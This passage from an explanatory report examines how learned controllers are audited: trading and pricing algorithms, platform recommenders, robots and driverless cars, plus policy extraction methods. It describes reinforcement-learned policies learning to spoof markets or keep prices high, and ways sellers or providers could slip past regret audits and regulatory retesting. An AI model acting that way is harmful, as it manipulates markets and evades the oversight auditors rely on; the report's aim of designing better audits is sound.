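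| Decision logs | Regulators can demand data needed to check compliance, and the Commission can order a platform to keep documents | No express duty to record propensities, random seeds or rejected candidates |
| Results of past experiments | The Commission can demand information and fine misleading answers | Investigators may not know which experiments to ask about |
| Weights and a working copy for replay | The Commission can order access to algorithms | The text mentions neither weights nor working copies |
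| New trials on the live feed | In Britain, Ofcom can require a test | The European Act doesn't spell out such a power |
| Proof that the audited version is the one running | The Commission can inspect premises and question staff | No express duty to commit to a version or attest it |

Most of these powers belong to the Commission. A private audit firm has an equally broad formal right to all relevant data, but if the platform refuses, the firm can only record the refusal in its report. Researchers can ask for data but have no right to test the model itself. Smaller platforms are exempt from these audits, even if they use the same kind of recommender.

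The Commission could close some of the gaps case by case. If it confirms that a platform breached the rules on systemic risk, the platform must submit an action plan that includes another independent audit and names the auditor and the method. The Commission decides whether the plan is adequate. If it upholds the TikTok finding, it could refuse any plan that doesn't include logged propensities, saved versions of the recommender, and a randomized trial of the redesigned feed.

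## How are trading and pricing algorithms audited today?

European trading firms largely audit themselves, while large platforms in the European Union must pay an outside firm to audit them every year. The technical rules for trading firms are more detailed, but their main purpose is to stop software from disrupting markets, so they cover limits and off switches more thoroughly than how a learned policy behaves within those limits.

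### The European rules

MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, covers any trading in which a computer decides when to send an order, at what price or in what quantity. An execution algorithm like Aiden would count, because it decides how aggressively to trade. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), a technical standard better known as RTS 6, sets out the detailed requirements.

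Before using a new or substantially updated algorithm, a firm must test it in an environment separate from its live systems. The tests must check that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working in stressed markets. A person designated by senior management then authorizes the release. The firm must also set limits in advance on the algorithm's orders and positions and on how many exchanges it uses.

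For every material change to its trading software, the firm must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. But the rule doesn't mention keeping a working copy of each version for replay.

Other requirements apply once the algorithm is in use:

| Requirement | What the firm must do | What this leaves open for a learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits | Block orders with extreme prices or unusual sizes, limit the number of messages, and stop a strategy after a set number of repeats | A harmful pattern of small orders can stay within every limit |
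| Kill function | Be able to cancel all unexecuted orders at once, and know which algorithm sent each one | Completed trades stand |
| Real-time monitoring | Generate alerts within five seconds of a problem | Staff still have to work out why the policy acted as it did |
| Surveillance | Scan all orders for signs of manipulation, and compare the firm's logs with the exchange's | The scan covers orders, not the inputs behind them |
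| Yearly stress test | Run the systems at twice the highest volumes of the past six months | A system can cope with the load while its policy makes bad decisions |
| Yearly self-assessment | Have risk staff review the algorithms and write a report, which internal auditors check and senior management approves | No outsider has to test the policy |

The surveillance system must also be able to "replay" past orders, meaning it can show what the firm sent to the market and when. This doesn't require running the policy again to check that it would make the same decision.

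### The 2026 briefing

On 26 February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published guidance on these rules, the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, to make supervision more consistent between countries. In its announcement, ESMA calls the briefing a "nonbinding convergence tool", and national regulators that depart from it don't have to explain why.

RTS 6 requires new tests after a substantial update, which the briefing defines as any change that may alter an algorithm's behavior, risks or compliance with the rules. ESMA lists retraining a machine learning component among the changes after which firms should consider retesting. For a policy that is retrained every night, this could mean new tests every day.

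The briefing also warns that small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change, but it doesn't specify how to measure the cumulative change or how much is too much. A firm could follow the advice by comparing each new version with the last fully tested one, or simply by noting the risk in a document.

ESMA's section on AI adds little to the existing rules. Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, and the AI Act doesn't currently treat algorithmic trading as a high-risk use. ESMA therefore asks national regulators to check how firms consider AI in their yearly self-assessments. It also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. ESMA doesn't specify what counts as an adequate explanation, so a firm could offer anything from a one-page summary to a detailed study of the network.

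The advice on pre-trade limits may be more useful for auditing a learned policy. ESMA says firms now use technologies such as reinforcement learning to generate trading signals, and asks them to consider its risks when setting limits. If an algorithm splits a client's order into small pieces, as Aiden does, the limits should apply to the total as well as to each piece. Firms should also count how often each limit blocks an order. If that number jumps after retraining, the policy has probably changed, even if no bad order has reached the market.

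### Order records and source code in the United States

For decades, American regulators investigated trading by sending brokers questionnaires on blue paper, and later by requesting the same information electronically. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes combining data from different systems as difficult, slow and prone to error. In 2012, the SEC told the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body to build a single record of orders across all the country's securities markets. They finished this record, the Consolidated Audit Trail, in 2024.

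The US Consolidated Audit Trail has recorded 154 trillion events in a single year, over ten times the 14.6 trillion a year expected in the original plan. Its initial budget for 2025 was more than $248 million, and its 2026 budget is about $156 million. In 2016, the SEC estimated that it would cost $55.8 million a year. The SEC has let the operators remove customers' names and addresses to protect their privacy, and in April 2026 it began a review of the whole system.

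In 2015, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, tried to examine the algorithms themselves by proposing Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. According to *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal*, by the law firm Davis Polk, firms would have had to keep their trading source code in repositories that CFTC staff could inspect without a subpoena. The proposal would also have made more trading firms register and required specific risk controls.

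In 2016, the CFTC's commissioners voted two to one to approve a revised version of the proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Reg AT). WatersTechnology's *CFTC Pushes Forward with Reg AT, Source Code Provision as Giancarlo Dissents* reports that the dissenter strongly attacked the source code provision. In 2020, after the commission's membership had changed, it voted three to two to drop the proposal. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) includes statements from both sides.

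Commissioner Behnam, who voted against withdrawal, pointed to the "flash crash" of May 2010 and to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 because of a coding error. He also argued that mandatory limits could have prevented a surge of messages in one futures market in 2019. Access without a subpoena might have let staff examine an algorithm before they had enough evidence to open a formal investigation.

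Opponents objected that source code is valuable intellectual property. Commissioner Quintenz called the source code provision "likely unconstitutional" and argued that firms and exchanges already have their own good reasons to prevent failures. Chairman Tarbert added that a fixed list of risk controls from 2015 would soon have been out of date. Neither of the two dissenters specifically defended the source code provision. Commissioner Berkovitz conceded that parts of the proposal "may have been a bridge too far", but wanted to keep working on the risk controls.

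The CFTC can still subpoena source code, but the code alone wouldn't help much with auditing a learned policy. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) notes that the source code of a deep neural network gives little information about its behavior. An auditor would also need the weights, the inputs and the reward function.

### What order records leave out

An order trail records the orders a controller sent, changed and canceled, and the trades that followed. It doesn't include the policy's inputs or its propensities (the probabilities it gave to each possible action), and without these an auditor may be unable to tell whether a suspicious pattern was manipulation.

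Suppose a trading firm's algorithm places 1,000 large sell orders in a month, cancels 950 of them within a second, and often buys the same shares soon afterwards. The algorithm may be placing fake sell orders to push the price down before it buys, an illegal practice known as spoofing. But the same order records could also come from an algorithm that routinely offers both to buy and to sell, and withdraws its offers whenever new price data arrive.

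An auditor who had the policy and its logged inputs could test the first explanation. If one of those inputs is the number of shares the firm still wants to buy, the auditor could set it to zero, leave everything else the same, and run the policy again. If the policy no longer places the sell orders, they were probably connected to the purchases. The order trail doesn't allow this test because it records only orders, and so leaves out how many shares the firm still wants to buy.

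Propensities would also help. An algorithm that makes a decision every second makes about 490,000 decisions in a month of trading. It could place 1,000 of these sell orders by choosing them with 0.2% probability at each decision, whatever the market was doing, or by choosing them almost every time in the few situations where they lower the price. An auditor may be able to infer which it did from order records, for example if the sell orders cluster just before purchases, but the propensities would show it directly.

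Neither test shows that anyone at the firm intended to manipulate the market. A policy rewarded for buying cheaply can learn to spoof by itself if prices respond to its orders during training. The auditor should therefore check whether prices in the training simulator responded to the policy's orders.

### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

Collusion between pricing algorithms is harder to detect than spoofing because each individual price can look normal. American courts generally require evidence that competitors made an agreement, usually in the form of communication. The US Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents, fits this approach because the department alleges that landlords shared confidential information through the software. But algorithms can learn to charge high prices without communicating.

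In an experiment by Calvano and colleagues, two copies of a simple learning algorithm competed in a simulated market. As Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* explains, each learned to respond to a price cut with a much larger one, and the threat of a price war kept both prices high. Hartline, Long and Zhang cite a critique by den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, who concluded that the simulations don't provide enough evidence that such algorithms systematically learn to collude. Hartline, Long and Zhang also cite a study of German gas stations by Assad and colleagues, who found that prices rose substantially in markets with two stations after both switched to algorithmic pricing.

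Algorithms can reach high prices even when they are too simple to retaliate against each other. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) simulated two sellers that used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward from each action. Each seller stored one estimate per price and nothing about its rival's prices, so it could not punish a price cut.

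In one experiment, learning algorithms set prices for two competing sellers. The sellers' costs were 0.10 and 0.20, and each customer valued each product at a random amount between 0 and 1. In a competitive market, the sellers would have charged 0.50 and 0.55. After a million rounds, the algorithms had usually settled on 0.60 and 0.65, which raised the sellers' profits by 6% and 7%. This happened because each algorithm's estimates didn't account for its rival also learning, and the resulting errors favored high prices. In other experiments, Q-learning bidders in auctions similarly settled on bids below the competitive level.

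### An audit based on regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang proposed a way to check for collusion using a seller's own data. A colluding seller keeps its price high even though it could earn more in the short run by undercutting its rivals. The audit measures how much profit the seller gives up by doing this.

The measure is called calibrated regret. For each price p that the seller used, the auditor calculates how much more it would have earned by charging some other price q every time it charged p, with its rivals' prices unchanged. The auditor takes the best q for each p, counts zero if no other price is better, and adds up the results:

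R = Σₚ max_q (1/T) Σₜ πₜ(p) [(q − c)xₜ(q) − (p − c)xₜ(p)]

Here T is the number of rounds, c is the seller's cost, πₜ(p) is the probability that the seller posts price p in round t, and xₜ(p) is the share of customers who buy at that price.

Suppose a seller's product costs $2 to make. In each of 1,000 rounds, one customer arrives, and the seller charges $6 with probability 0.8 and $5 with probability 0.2. The product sells to 30% of customers at $6 and 50% at $5.

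| Price charged | Average profit | Average profit at the other price | Gain from switching | Share of rounds | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $4 × 0.3 = $1.20 | $1.50 | $0.30 | 0.8 | $0.24 |
| $5 | $3 × 0.5 = $1.50 | $1.20 | None | 0.2 | $0 |

The calibrated regret is 24 cents per round. A seller learning to maximize its own profit would charge $5 increasingly often, and its regret would shrink towards zero. If the regret stays at 24 cents, the seller fails the audit.

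A simpler measure, external regret, compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned by charging the best single price in every round. This measure can miss collusion when a seller has information about its customers. In one example from the 2024 paper, a seller with a cost of 0.10 can recognize customers who value both products at 0.50 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same high price as its rival. It earns about 0.178 per customer, slightly more than the 0.177 it would earn from the best single price, so it has no external regret. But it would earn 0.191 if it charged 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66, and calibrated regret detects this missed profit.

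### What the regret audit needs

For every round, the auditor needs the price the seller charged, how much it sold, and the probability it gave to each price. The audit doesn't require source code or data from rivals.

The auditor has to estimate sales at the prices the seller didn't charge, using the same weighting by propensity as in off-policy evaluation.

The 2024 method works only if the seller has some chance of choosing each possible price in every round. A seller that always charges $4.99 and never $5.00 would fail, even if it had no connection with its rivals. It could pass by sometimes choosing a price at random, but this could cost it some profit.

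The 2025 version drops this requirement. If the seller never tried a price, the auditor assumes the highest sales at that price consistent with the data. Since raising a price doesn't attract more customers, sales at $5.00 can't be higher than sales at $4.99, so skipping $5.00 adds at most a cent per sale to the seller's regret. But a seller can't hide collusion by skipping prices, because to pass it has to show that lower prices would not have earned it more. If the seller in the main example always charged $6, the auditor would have no evidence about sales at $5 and would assume that every customer would buy at that price. The estimated regret would be $3 − $1.20 = $1.80, and the seller would fail.

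The audit can need a huge amount of data. For the two-price example, suppose the auditor wants to pass sellers whose regret is at most 10 cents and fail those whose regret is at least 20 cents, with 95% confidence each way. The formula in the 2025 paper gives about 5.3 million rounds. With 19 possible prices up to $1, each charged at least 1% of the time, and a threshold of one cent, it gives about 700 billion rounds. These numbers guarantee the result in the worst case, so fewer rounds might be enough in practice. Even so, Hartline, Wang and Zhang say the method is best suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

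The auditor also may not know the seller's costs. The method resolves this uncertainty in the seller's favor by using the plausible cost that makes its regret lowest. If $3.50 were a plausible cost for the product in the example, the seller's regret would be zero, because both prices would earn an average of 75 cents at that cost. The first of the Q-learning sellers had an estimated regret of about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.10, twice the example threshold of 0.006. At an assumed cost of 0.30, its estimated regret was only 0.003, so an auditor who considered that cost plausible would have passed the seller. To prevent this, auditors need evidence about costs, such as invoices or the cost figure that the seller entered into its pricing software.

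### High prices without threats

Even a seller that passes the audit can end up charging high prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues) studies markets in which one seller commits to a no-regret algorithm, meaning that its regret shrinks towards zero over time, and the other seller then looks for a profitable way to price against it. The paper proves that if the second seller earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random, prices end up within a constant factor of what a monopolist would charge. Numerical results suggest that this factor is at least 0.74.

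A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the product costs nothing to make, and each customer buys from the cheaper seller as long as the price is no more than $10. Competition should push the price close to zero. But suppose the second seller ignores its rival and charges $10 or $4.99 with equal probability. The first seller can charge $4.98 and win every customer, or charge $9.99 and win half of them, for an average of about $5.00 across all customers. A no-regret algorithm will learn to charge $9.99. Customers then pay $7.49 on average, although neither seller has threatened the other.

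With a better mix of prices, the two sellers earn nearly the same amount. If the first seller's algorithm keeps calibrated regret low, there is a mix for which neither seller can earn more by switching algorithms, so high prices can last.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang respond that the audit would still catch the second seller. That seller earns about $2.50 per customer in the example but could earn $9.98 by always charging one cent less than its rival, so its regret is almost $7.50. They note that if both sellers have vanishing calibrated regret, prices can't stay above the competitive level. They also prove that this isn't true of external regret. In one market they construct, both sellers' external regret vanishes even though one manipulates the other into charging high prices.

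The audit therefore has to cover every seller in the market, including those that set prices by a simple rule or by hand. According to *Quanta Magazine*, Hartline favors banning all pricing algorithms that don't keep calibrated regret low. Aaron Roth, one of Arunachaleswaran's co-authors, points out that a seller can have high regret just by being "kind of dumb", which has never been illegal. Under such a ban, a shop with a badly designed pricing program would fail the same test as a shop that deliberately kept prices high.

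## How are robots and driverless vehicles audited today?

Regulators treat robots mainly as machines and driverless cars mainly as vehicles. They set safety requirements that a product must meet before sale, then rely heavily on the manufacturer to report what goes wrong. In the European Union, the AI Act sets the most detailed duties for the software. But most of those duties never applied directly to cars, and since an amendment in 2026 they no longer apply directly to machinery, which includes most robots.

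### The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The Act reserves its strictest duties for high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI with a use listed in the Act, such as helping to keep road traffic or the water supply safe. This group could include a learned policy that sets traffic signals. The second is AI in regulated products that need an outside assessment before sale, such as AI used as a safety component of a lift.

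| Duty | What the Act requires | What this leaves open for a learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs | The system must record events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications | Which details of each decision to record |
| Technical documentation | The provider must describe the design, the tests and "what the system is designed to optimise for" | How precisely to describe the reward function |
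| Robustness | A system that keeps learning must limit the risk that biased outputs distort its later inputs | Feedback in a system that doesn't keep learning |
| Substantial modification | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or any change of purpose, requires a new assessment | How much retraining a provider can plan in advance |
| Access for authorities | Authorities can see documentation and data sets, and source code as a last resort | Whether a simulator counts as a data set |

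The documentation duty should at least make a provider describe its reward function. But a description such as "to walk quickly without falling" might suffice, and it would leave out how much weight the designers gave to speed relative to avoiding falls.

The robustness duty covers a problem specific to systems that learn in use. Suppose a cleaning robot gets stuck at a junction, learns to avoid it, and so never collects the data that would correct the mistake. The provider would have to reduce this kind of feedback. The clause doesn't cover a frozen policy, although a frozen policy's actions also affect what it observes next. The Act also doesn't specify how to measure robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) analyzes the legal terms to help people writing standards and benchmarks.

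A provider can avoid a new assessment by describing future changes in the initial assessment, much as the FDA allows for medical devices. An auditor should check that the description is narrow enough to test, because one like "monthly retraining on new data" could cover almost any change in behavior.

Authorities can demand source code only if they need it to judge compliance and if the documents, data and tests have proved insufficient. The outside bodies that assess some products before sale can also get the trained model and its parameters, again as a last resort.

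*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) turns the Act's duties into specific checks. Some are controls, which check procedures and safeguards, and others are tests of how a system behaves. All seven checks on human oversight are controls, including the one for manual override, so an auditor of a robot should also trigger the override and time the response. Five of the seven checks on robustness are tests, but none of the seven covers feedback loops.

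### What the 2026 amendment changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the recitals, the reasons for the delay were late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment procedures.

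Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A provider could release a controller in July 2028 and keep retraining it. It is debatable whether new weights alone count as a change of design. If they don't, the controller could remain exempt through years of retraining, leaving an auditor with little to enforce.

The amendment also moved machinery to the list of products that already included cars and aircraft. The logging, documentation and robustness duties don't apply directly to products on that list. Requirements for the AI in a warehouse robot will therefore come mainly through the Machinery Regulation, and those for a driverless car through vehicle law. Under the AI Act, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new technical rules for vehicles, so those rules may still include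 them.

*The EU AI Act's Machinery Exemption*, a note on surgical robots by the law firm Sidley, describes continuing uncertainty about how to classify AI functions in products that combine several technologies.

Member states may now allow manufacturers of machinery and vehicles to test high-risk AI in real conditions, under a plan agreed with the authorities. Auditors could get better evidence by asking for the plan to include the situations where the simulator is least reliable.

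### Robots under machinery law

The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. As *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* points out, it doesn't use the term "AI" and has only a few provisions on smart robots, which refer to various kinds of autonomous and self-learning machinery. For control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", the main ones are:

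- The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space.
- It must be able to record data on the decisions of its safety software, and the data must remain available for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

Machines must also identify the software they need to operate safely. They must record each version of safety software installed after sale and keep that record for five years after the installation. An auditor could use these records to check which version was running when a robot fell. However, the regulation requires them only so that a manufacturer can prove compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. An injured worker can't use the regulation to demand the records.

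The regulation requires an outside assessment of self-evolving machine learning only where the software performs a safety function. A program that detects people and stops the robot clearly performs one. Spot's walking policy is meant to move the robot, so the manufacturer might be able to assess that policy without an outside body, even though a fall on a staircase could injure someone below. The AI Act's amended definition of a safety component also includes any component whose failure endangers health and safety, but this makes little difference now that machinery is on the other list.

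It is also unclear whether the term "self-evolving" covers a frozen policy. If regulators decide it covers only systems that keep learning after deployment, manufacturers could avoid the extra rules by releasing a new frozen policy every month.

Technical standards could settle some of these questions, but they are incomplete. *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (2026) reports that no published standard for a specific type of machine covers industrial mobile robots that must actively balance, such as humanoids. This gap affects even basic features like the emergency stop, because cutting the power, which stops a robot arm, can make a humanoid fall on the person who pressed the button.

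The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from December 2026, gives manufacturers another reason to keep good records. It treats software as a product, and Sidley notes that an AI component can lead to a strict liability claim even if it complies with the AI Act. A court can also presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence.

### Why a slower policy can be a more dangerous one

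A robot that shares a workspace with people has to stay far enough away to stop in time. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the required distance as

d = vₕ(T + vᵣ/a) + vᵣT + vᵣ²/(2a) + c

where vₕ is the person's speed, vᵣ the robot's speed, T its reaction time and a its braking rate. The last term, c, allows for an outstretched arm and for errors in measuring position. For a person walking at 1.6 meters per second, a robot moving at 1 meter per second, a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, braking at 2 meters per second squared and an allowance of 0.33 meters, the distance is 1.90 meters.

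The time the policy takes to compute an action is part of T. If a new version takes 100 milliseconds longer, the robot needs another 26 centimeters, even if it chooses the same actions. Comparing the two versions' actions on recorded situations would not reveal this delay, so the auditor has to measure it separately.

In one of the paper's examples, a workstation has room for only 1.5 meters of separation. The robot could meet the requirement by slowing to about 0.72 meters per second, but with the extra 100 milliseconds, it would again be too close.

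A single late command can cause an injury, so an audit can't rely on average delay. A policy that acts 50 times a second and meets its deadline 99% of the time still misses it 1,800 times an hour. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* recommends proving a firm limit on the delay or showing that an independent backup takes over in time.

The same paper recommends recording how often the safety filter changes the policy's commands, for how long and by how much. Frequent changes aren't necessarily a bad sign if the designers meant the filter to handle the situations that trigger it, but they are more worrying if the safety argument assumed that the filter would rarely act.

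### An audit of hospital robots

*Auditing a Robotic System for the AI Act* (Lucaj, Bok and van der Smagt, 2026) presents an audit framework for robots that rely on reinforcement learning and applies it to robots that clean ventilation systems in EU hospitals. The framework turns the Act's requirements, including risk management, human oversight and monitoring after release, into audit criteria and working practices for each stage of the robot's life. It also has to deal with the sim-to-real gap (differences between simulation and the real world), a policy that is hard to interpret, and responsibility divided among several parties.

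They found that auditing helped with compliance and improved the system when the audit started early. But they judged existing audit methods insufficient because these were designed mainly for software and supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. Much of the evidence that a robot complies comes from simulation, and good results there don't guarantee safety in a real building.

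Suppose a duct-cleaning robot completes 10,000 simulated runs without damaging anything. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate in the simulator is 0.03%. If it then completes 30 real runs without damage, the upper bound for real ducts is about 10%. The simulated runs can justify a lower figure for real ducts only if other evidence shows that the simulator matches them.

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* proposes a release rule that would expose this weakness. A robot passes only if the lower confidence bound on its real-world success rate is high enough and the upper bound on its rate of safety violations is low enough. If the limit on violations were 1%, the robot with 30 perfect runs would fail, because it would need about 300 perfect runs to pass. The paper also recommends reporting results for the worst condition. A robot that works well in dry ducts might slip in damp ones,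 and 30 runs might include no damp ducts.

Divided responsibility also makes robots harder to audit. One company might build a robot, another train its policy, and a third run it in a hospital that supplies the duct plans. If the robot gets stuck because a plan is out of date, each company may hold only part of the evidence. The amended AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. Buyers of robots could put similar terms in their contracts and specify who keeps the logs and who must give them to an auditor.

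Because the Act's high-risk duties no longer apply directly to machinery, an auditor who reuses the hospital framework will have to link its criteria to the Machinery Regulation. The need for real-world evidence is the same under either law.

### Recorders, crash reports and safety cases

European authorities approve each type of car before sale, largely under United Nations regulations. Modulos' *AI governance for automotive from type approval to the EU AI Act* summarizes three that matter for automated driving. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life. Regulation 156 requires them to have a system for managing software updates, including updates to AI models, and Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping. UN negotiators have also drafted a broader regulation on automated driving, which relies on safety cases and on audits of how manufacturers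 manage safety.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and order recalls, while states can decide whether driverless cars may use their roads.

These regimes produce four main kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it contains | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | Speed, braking and other readings from the seconds around a crash | Dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash |
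| Automation-state recorder | When the system switched on or off, asked a driver to take over, or began an emergency maneuver | Why the system chose that maneuver |
| Crash reports | Details of crashes that companies must report to NHTSA | Near misses and traffic violations |
| Safety case | The manufacturer's argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for a stated use | Hazards that nobody thought of |

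The automation-state recorder required by Regulation 157 was designed for cars with a driver. It can help establish whether a person or the software was in control before an accident. In a car with no driver, this is usually obvious, so the recorder is much less useful.

A safety case is useful for auditing a controller because it breaks a broad claim into parts that an auditor can check. The claim that a car won't enter a closed road might depend on three others: its sensors recognize cones and barriers, its planning software treats them as a closure, and the car stops safely if it is unsure. The auditor can ask for evidence for each claim. A single failure on the road may then show which part of the argument was wrong.

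*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* suggests measuring the share of safety requirements that have a test someone can run. "The robot shall yield to pedestrians" doesn't count until the designers restate it as a measurable condition, such as a minimum distance. This measure shows how much of a safety case relies on requirements without such a test, but not whether the existing tests are good.

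### The Waymo freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026), Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

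Crash recorders and crash reports would contain little information about these incidents if there were no collisions. California still restricted the cars because of how they had behaved, which is a good reason for regulators to require reports of serious traffic violations and near misses as well as crashes.

Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix on 30 November. A recall of driverless cars often means a software update. The auditor then has to check that the update fixes the fault without causing others, and that every car has received it.

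Waymo's overall safety record looks much better than these events might suggest. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

### What the crash figures can show

For example, if human drivers would have had four injury crashes per million miles, or 1,080 in total, Waymo's cars would have had about 194. Allowing for chance, the reduction would be between about 79% and 85%, so luck wouldn't explain the difference. The comparison could still be wrong if the human drivers faced different roads, traffic or weather, or if people reported their crashes less often.

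The same total says almost nothing about construction closures. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* estimates the chance of harm from a hazard by multiplying how often people are exposed to it, how likely it is to lead to a dangerous event, and how likely they are to be unable to avoid injury. Suppose that Waymo's cars met a closure once every 100,000 miles, handled one in ten wrongly, and caused an injury in one of every 50 of those cases:

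2,700 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 5.4 injury crashes

Eliminating all of them would raise the overall reduction from 82% to about 82.5%. The overall figure would therefore be almost the same for a car that drove into every tenth closure as for one that never drove into any.

Crash totals are also weak evidence about deaths, which are much rarer than injuries. Even with no fatal crashes in 270 million miles, the 95% upper bound on the fatal crash rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles. The average for all American driving is only slightly higher, at a little over one death per 100 million miles.

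The age of the data also matters, because the analysis ended in June, more than four months before the freeway ban. The analysis combined miles from different software versions, and many miles on city streets may be weak evidence of how the vehicles drive on freeways. An auditor should ask for results broken down by software version, road type and situation, with the number of miles or encounters for each.

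Waymo's cars share software, so their mistakes aren't independent. Human drivers who reach a road closure each decide what to do, but a fault that affects one Waymo car there may affect them all. Several cars entering the same closure may therefore be evidence of one fault rather than several. A correct update could fix that fault throughout the fleet, which is an advantage over retraining human drivers one at a time.

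### What an auditor would need to explain the failure

The public facts are consistent with several explanations, and only some involve the policy that decides how to drive.

| Possible explanation | What the decision log would show | Would it point to the driving policy? |
|---|---|---|
| The recognition software missed the cones | No closure in the processed observation | No |
| The map listed the road as open, but the sensors detected a closure | Conflicting information in the observation | Possibly, if the policy had to choose between them |
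| The policy recognized the closure but entered anyway | A closure in the observation and a high probability of entering | Yes |
| A remote worker told the car to continue | A human instruction or override | Probably not |

The public doesn't know how much reinforcement learning contributed to these decisions. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Waymo researchers tested a combination of reinforcement learning and training that copies human drivers. *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) mentions Tesla's attempt to plan its cars' behavior with a method inspired by MuZero, a reinforcement learning program that mastered chess and Go. Neither example proves that the company used the method in its cars on the road, let alone that the method caused a particular mistake.

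If the log showed that the policy had recognized the closure, the auditor could replay the approach in a simulator, moving the barriers or removing the patrol cars to see what changed the decision. Knowing how the policy was trained would then help explain the fault. A policy trained by reinforcement learning might have entered because its reward for making progress outweighed the penalty for crossing a barrier. One trained to copy human drivers might have had too few closures in its training data, or might have copied construction vehicles that were allowed through.

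## Can extracted rules or a formal proof stand in for the policy?

If a log shows that a driving policy detected a road closure and entered the closed road anyway, the auditor will want to read the rule it followed. A neural network contains only weights, so it has no written rule. The auditor can instead build a simpler model that imitates the policy and read that, or try to prove that the policy never takes a particular harmful action. So far, both approaches work mainly on small control tasks.

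### How to build a surrogate policy

A surrogate policy is a simpler model that imitates the deployed one. It is often a decision tree, which applies a series of tests to the situation, such as whether the ball is left of the paddle, and selects an action from the results. If the tree is fitted only to a recording of the deployed policy's decisions, small errors soon lead it into situations that the deployed policy never visits, and the recording has no examples of what to do there.

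Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER:

1. Run the network and record each situation along with the action it chose.
2. Give each situation a weight, w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a). V is the future reward expected from following the network, and Q is the future reward expected from taking action a first and then following the network.
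3. Resample the data so that situations appear in proportion to their weights, and fit a decision tree.
4. Run the tree, and record the situations it reaches along with the action the network would have chosen in each.
5. Add these to the data and repeat from step 2. At the end, keep the tree that performs best.

An older method, DAgger, also runs the tree and uses the network's actions to correct it, but weights all situations equally. VIPER gives more weight to situations where a wrong action loses more points. If the worst action in one situation loses 20 points and the worst in another loses 1, the first gets 20 times the weight. For the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that scored perfectly, while DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score.

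VIPER's weights measure lost reward, which isn't always the same as harm. If a robot's reward function barely penalizes bumping into people, VIPER will give little weight to matching the network's behavior near them. An auditor could base the weights on expected injuries instead.

### How well surrogates perform

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, started with trees of up to 1,024 leaves, the end points that hold the actions. They removed rarely used branches, keeping each cut only if the reward stayed high enough. On a simulated lunar landing task, the full tree earned 90% of the network's reward and a 32-leaf tree earned 78%. On the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the full tree earned only 56%.

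Pruning like this can remove the branches a safety auditor needs to see. A branch that handles wet landings might be used once in 10,000 stair climbs, so removing it would hardly change the average reward.

Ordinary trees are also poorly suited to continuous actions, such as the force of a motor, because each leaf holds a single value. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) puts a linear formula in each leaf and lets each condition combine several measurements. Its rules for swinging a pendulum upright consist of three conditions and four formulas, while an ordinary tree for the same task takes more than 200 lines. The table compares the two kinds of surrogate on five of the paper's nine tasks. Error is the mean squared difference between the surrogate's actions and the policy's, in thousandths, and size is the number of conditions and coefficients.

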